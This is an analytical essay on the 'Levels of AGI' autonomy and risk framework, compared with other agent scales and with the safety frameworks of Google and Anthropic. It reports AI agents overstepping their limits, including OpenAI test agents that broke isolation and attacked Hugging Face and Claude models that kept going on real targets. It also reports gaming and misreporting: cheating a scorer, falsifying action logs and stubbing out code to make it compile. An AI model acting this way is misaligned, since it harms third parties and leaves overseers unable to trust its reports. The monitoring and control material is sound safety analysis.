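The 26% figure depends heavily on where the rater, an AI model, drew the line between close direction and supervision. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude investigate how people and AI had done them, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that the company plans to bring in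 independent evaluators to monitor its key metrics.

If "fully autonomous" means that no person takes part, the forecast has held up so far. Even a company that builds these models and uses them heavily reports no fully autonomous work in its research. If the phrase also covers a system that works for many hours without step-by-step guidance, agents arrived several tiers earlier than forecast. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

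The strict meaning is better because the Expert level already covers an AI that leads the work under supervision. But it makes the forecast hard to refute. A system doesn't reach the Agent level if even one person has to approve the final result, and the table gives no "possible" threshold for that level, so an early agent wouldn't strictly contradict it.

The table looks too cautious about the next level down, AI as an Expert. It lists this level as likely with Expert AGI, but a quarter of Anthropic's research already works roughly this way, with models that nobody has shown to be Expert AGIs.

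### The condition of aligned action

Morris and colleagues also respond to the claim that agents have already arrived. They write that their definition of the Agent level implies a system that can act "in an aligned fashion" (as people want it to) "without continuous human oversight" and consult people when it should.

Current agents may not meet this condition. During the Bun translation, Sumner asked for all the code to compile, and Claude took this as permission to replace functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. It also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds, and Sumner had to tell the copies of Claude that reviewed the code to reject it. Earlier, he had to ban commands that several copies had run because they interfered with one another's work. An assistant that knew when to consult people would probably have asked before removing the contents of a function.

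Anthropic does not rely on its agents to behave well either. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. According to Mint, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked over 20,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human each week.

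These agents work largely without continuous human oversight, but an automated monitor checks them continuously. The low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents seldom misbehave or that the monitor seldom detects it when they do. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has doubts about its agents.

The condition makes the forecast defensible but weakens the idea that higher capability unlocks higher autonomy. Knowing when to consult people is an ability that a benchmark could test, but acting as people want is a tendency, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* separates from ability. A system could outperform 99% of skilled adults at most tasks and still pursue goals that nobody asked for. No performance tier can therefore guarantee the trustworthiness that the Agent level requires, and Morris and colleagues list misalignment among that level's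 example risks. The table would be more consistent if it required both a given capability level and separate evidence of alignment for agents.

### Scales built around the user and the agent

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on capability, they describe how, at each of the five levels, the same agent with the same model and tools would answer the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

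- **Operator**: the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
- **Collaborator**: the two share a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant**: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
- **Approver**: the agent involves the user only when it needs something like a password or permission for an important step.
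- **Observer**: the user can read the activity logs and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene.

"Consultant" here means nearly the opposite of what it means on the DeepMind scale, where the AI is the consultant and the person is in charge.

Feng and colleagues also criticize earlier frameworks for suggesting that powerful capabilities help only at the higher autonomy levels. This criticism would not be entirely fair to Morris and colleagues, who argue that lower levels may remain desirable as capability grows. Both groups think people should choose the level. Feng and colleagues are more useful to designers because they describe what the user can do at each level and what tends to go wrong. For instance, they warn that approvers may lose interest and approve everything without looking.

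They also propose a way to measure autonomy, which the DeepMind scale lacks. Testers run an agent on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they repeat the test with a user who gives approvals, then with one who gives advice, and so on. If the target is 80% and the agent scores 60% alone, 72% with approvals and 85% with advice, it would be rated as a system whose user is a consultant.

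This procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends mainly on capability, so it doesn't quite measure what their definition describes. A designer could still require an agent that succeeds alone to ask permission at every step. The test would measure unlocking very well, though, because it shows which autonomy levels a system could support on a given set of tasks.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues instead of DeepMind's. It misreads the DeepMind framework by describing autonomy as a central axis of capability, since Morris and colleagues rate autonomy and capability separately. An assessor may find the user's role easier to check, because the product shows whether a user can edit the plan or only stop the agent.

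Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt the levels of driving automation into a scale from A.0 (none) to A.5 (full). They rate ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3, and a Waymo car at A.4. The car has the highest autonomy of the four but less generality than either language model, which again shows that a system doesn't need to be general to work largely by itself.

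They differ most from Morris and colleagues on full autonomy. They write that it is not a desirable goal, because the people responsible for the system lose control of it. They allow an exception only if the system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned and its capabilities are significantly limited. Morris and colleagues expect full autonomy to become likely with Exceptional AGI and ASI, which would not meet the last condition because they would be the most capable systems ever built.

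## Which risks the framework ties to each level

Morris and colleagues assign risks to their levels in two ways, by how capable a system is and by how much of the work people hand over to it. Losing control of a fully autonomous system is one of these risks.

### Risks by capability

Morris and colleagues distinguish three kinds of risk. Misuse risk comes from people, and alignment risk comes from systems that pursue something other than what people wanted. Structural risk comes from the way a technology changes economies and relations between countries, even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended. The researchers expect different kinds of risk to dominate at different levels.

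| Capability | Risks they expect |
|---|---|
| All Narrow AI, Emerging AGI, Competent AGI | Mostly human actions, meaning accidental, incidental or malicious misuse; botched tasks |
| Expert AGI | Economic disruption and job displacement; fewer botched tasks |
| Exceptional AGI, ASI | Extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators; a large military or political advantage for the first country to reach ASI |

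The last row is based on a familiar thought experiment. A system with a badly specified goal might deceive its makers to achieve it, and they may not notice if it outperforms them at a broad range of tasks.

Some risks depend on the order and speed of progress rather than the level. A system that masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning may be more dangerous than one that learns them in the reverse order, even if both have the same rating. Rapid progress from one level to the next could also destabilise international relations if diplomacy and regulation can't keep up.

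Morris and colleagues are not quite consistent about when AI will displace workers. They match OpenAI's charter, which they read as a threshold for replacing labour, to Exceptional AGI, but in discussing risks they expect job displacement at Expert AGI. Perhaps displacement begins at Expert and becomes general at Exceptional. But it could easily start at Competent, since an employer who can get median work at a tenth of the price has no need to wait for 90th-percentile work.

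The claim that botched tasks become less of a problem as AI improves may also be wrong. Suppose an office gives an assistant 100 tasks a week and it gets 10 of them wrong. A better assistant gets 1% wrong, so the office gives it 5,000 tasks a week and stops checking them. It now makes 50 unchecked errors a week.

### Risks by autonomy

The second list follows the six autonomy levels. Morris and colleagues present these as examples of the risks that each level introduces.

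| Autonomy level | Example risks |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Those that exist already |
| 1, AI as a Tool | De-skilling, for instance through over-reliance; disruption of established industries |
| 2, AI as a Consultant | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3, AI as a Collaborator | Treating the AI as a person, including one-sided emotional attachments; rapid societal change |
| 4, AI as an Expert | Widespread ennui; mass labour displacement; a decline in the sense that humans are exceptional |
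| 5, AI as an Agent | Misalignment; concentration of power |

Someone who always uses a translation app may never learn the language (de-skilling), and someone who asks a language model for a summary may accept it without opening the document (over-trust). Both problems can arise without a malicious user or a system with goals of its own.

The framework ties a few risks to a level that is too low or too high. Users confided in ELIZA, a simple rule-based chat program, in the 1960s, so people can become emotionally attached to a system that can't act as an equal partner. The risks also accumulate from level to level. An office that moves from consulting an AI to letting it run a process can still trust it too much, and that problem is probably worse than before.

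Designers can act on this list more easily than on the capability list. Morris and colleagues write that capability supplies the prerequisites for risk, but that the interface, task, setting and user also have a large effect on it. A company can't easily make a model less capable, but it can change the interface or limit the tasks.

The two lists agree as long as people use each system at the autonomy level that Morris and colleagues forecast for it. For example, they expect agents to arrive with Exceptional AGI, and both lists put misalignment there. The lists differ when a company lets a system that is only an Emerging AGI act as an agent. The capability list then highlights human misuse, while the autonomy list highlights misalignment. Two AI companies had to report cases of this kind in the summer of 2026.

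### The agent incidents of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their assigned tasks.

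The attack grew out of a collective effort to cheat on the test. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The details call for some caution. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI published its own findings the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR had not seen them beforehand and did not check them.

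Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models were instructed that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the access open.

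The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

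### Whether the incidents refute the ordering

No published evidence places any of these models above Emerging AGI with confidence. Yet hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their task, and some tried to fool their automated scorer. This resembles a small version of the deception that Morris and colleagues expect mostly at Exceptional AGI, three tiers higher, although they meant a system that deceives its human operators.

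The wording of "Levels of AGI" leaves room for this. It says that risks below Expert AGI "likely stem more from human actions", not that all of them do, and that extreme risks are "most likely to emerge" near the top of the scale. Nothing extreme happened in July, and human error played a large part in both cases. Anthropic's case fits the lower tiers fairly well, since models acting on false instructions come close to accidental misuse. OpenAI's is harder to fit, because a mistaken belief about their surroundings doesn't explain why agents joined an attack they had recognised as out of scope.

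Uneven performance across skills offers a better defence. Morris and colleagues expect a general system to have some skills well above its overall tier, and to warrant more autonomy where it is strong. An Emerging AGI that is Expert or better at hacking could therefore bring some of the risks of a higher tier. This is probably right, but it makes the overall rating less useful. If one strong skill can bring a risk forward by three tiers, a developer can't use the overall rating to decide when to start guarding against that risk, and needs a rating for the particular skill.

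Jaggedness also doesn't explain Anthropic's incidents well, since its models got in using what Anthropic calls basic techniques, and internet access mattered more than exceptional skill. Skill also can't explain why one model stopped and another did not. That depends on what a system tends to do, which the performance tiers don't measure. Anthropic notes that the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving more appropriately, but three isolated incidents can't establish that. If the pattern held, this part of the risk would fall as capability rose, the opposite of what the framework's ordering suggests.

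Another difficulty is that the levels rate one system at a time. According to METR, the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. An examiner could rate the whole group as one system, but would have to know in advance that the agents would form a group.

The incidents most undermine the advice of Morris and colleagues to test dangerous abilities in an isolated environment, because both companies were trying to do this and the tests themselves caused the harm. The advice is still sound, since a company that skips such tests will learn about the same abilities from its customers. But the principle of "potential, not deployment" no longer separates a safe stage from a risky one, and Anthropic now wants test environments to meet the same security standard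 as any other system that runs its models.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The answers would help to show how much the incidents had to do with capability. If the training rewarded agents for passing tests by any means, a less capable model with the same training might have tried the same thing and failed. The framework's ordering of risks would then describe when misaligned behaviour succeeds, but would be a poor guide to when it begins.

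### Exceptional AGI as the scope of a safety plan

Google DeepMind has used the levels directly in its safety research. In April 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presented the framework as a way to assess potential risks as well as measure progress. The paper it announced, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), plans for Exceptional AGI and covers only severe harm, meaning incidents that could significantly harm humanity.

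Shah and colleagues write that different capabilities enable different harms, so nobody can pinpoint one level at which the risks will emerge. They chose Exceptional AGI "for illustrative purposes". This departs from the 2023 ordering, and Legg and Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

They sort risks by the kind of defence that works against them.

| Risk area | What happens | Their example |
|---|---|---|
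| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | An AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | An AI running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance |
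| Structural risks | Harm arises from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented it | None as specific |

Shah and colleagues allow the areas to overlap, as they do in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents fit misalignment because they recognised that they were exceeding their task. Claude's behaviour was mostly closer to a mistake, until Opus 4.7 recognised a real target and continued. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" loosely enough to include even a bias that the model picked up in training.

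Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out structural risks, which usually need new norms or institutions rather than technical fixes, and mistakes, which they think ordinary safety engineering can mostly handle. One of their four remedies for mistakes is to improve the AI's capabilities, which supports the claim that AI botches fewer tasks at higher levels. Another is to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, which a company may find harder to do as its systems improve.

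Exceptional AGI is hard to oversee because a system performing at the 99th percentile is better at the work than nearly everyone qualified to check it. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI to help with the checking, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. As a second line of defence, they would limit the model's access and monitor its actions, as if it were an employee who might be disloyal. The 2026 incidents suggest that developers need this second line well before Exceptional AGI. This is consistent with the approach of Shah and colleagues, who want defences that developers can put in place quickly at any time.

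The level also determines which risks the plan postpones. The plan excludes superintelligence, because it would probably have abilities that nobody has yet thought to defend against. It also excludes goal drift, in which a system's goals change because it reasons its way to new concepts. Postponing these risks is safe only if researchers can anticipate them. Shah and colleagues assume that general capability won't jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

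That assumption allows for very fast progress. If AI systems take over AI research, effort could grow so quickly that a system passes through every step from Exceptional AGI to ASI with little time for anyone to study them. Shah and colleagues reply that AI can speed up safety research too, but admit that it is hard to predict whether safety research would benefit as much as capabilities research. The decision to postpone superintelligence depends heavily on whether it would.

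### The thresholds that trigger action

Google's rules for its own models, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026), are built around "Critical Capability Levels" and don't use the AGI levels as triggers. Google derives each Critical Capability Level by working out how a model could contribute to severe harm and what minimum abilities it would need to do so.

| Area | Critical Capability Level, in short | Recommended security |
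|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber attacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
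| AI research, acceleration | Has contributed to AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 |
| AI research, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | Level 4 |

The security levels describe how well Google protects a model from theft or tampering. Before general release, a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

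To assess misuse risk, Google compares the harm people could do with the model to the harm they could do without generative AI. The result can differ greatly from the model's percentile among skilled adults, which shows whether it could replace an expert. Misuse depends more on how much a novice gains. A model that knows only as much as the median chemist would be rated Competent at chemistry, but it could still greatly help someone who knows no chemistry.

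The thresholds for AI research are closer to the DeepMind levels, since the higher one compares a model with teams of professional researchers. The lower one depends on what the model has already done inside the company, whereas under the fourth principle of *Levels of AGI*, potential alone should count.

Google also has lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels. A model reaches one of these when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google treats this as the point above which misalignment risks may begin. A system with uneven abilities could acquire these two long before it was Exceptional at most tasks. This threshold matches the events of July better than the 2023 ordering does.

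The first version of these rules, from May 2024, dealt mainly with misuse. Google DeepMind (2025) said in February 2025 that it was adding an approach to misaligned systems that deliberately undermine human control. The newsletter frontierrisk reviewed the latest revision in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It welcomed the tracked levels but objected that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

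Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the rules to the company's newest model. Google assessed Argon separately in each area and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated. But the blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

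Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, sound more like the DeepMind scheme because they form a single scale. Morris and colleagues describe them as modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The leading models of 2023 were at the second level. Each level specifies dangerous capabilities that a model may have and the containment and release measures it then requires, whereas the Levels of AGI don't require any precautions.

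Morris and colleagues suggested connecting the two schemes by adding test items for the capabilities in Anthropic's levels to an AGI benchmark, so that each rating would correspond to specific risks and precautions. However, they chose not to build such a benchmark. A single rating would also hide the results on the few items that matter for safety, because a system could pass or fail most of the benchmark regardless of how it did on those items.

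No law or official body appears to have adopted the Levels of AGI, whereas US transport policy has adopted the levels of driving automation. If a regulator used "Expert AGI" in a rule today, there would be no agreed test for which systems the rule covered.
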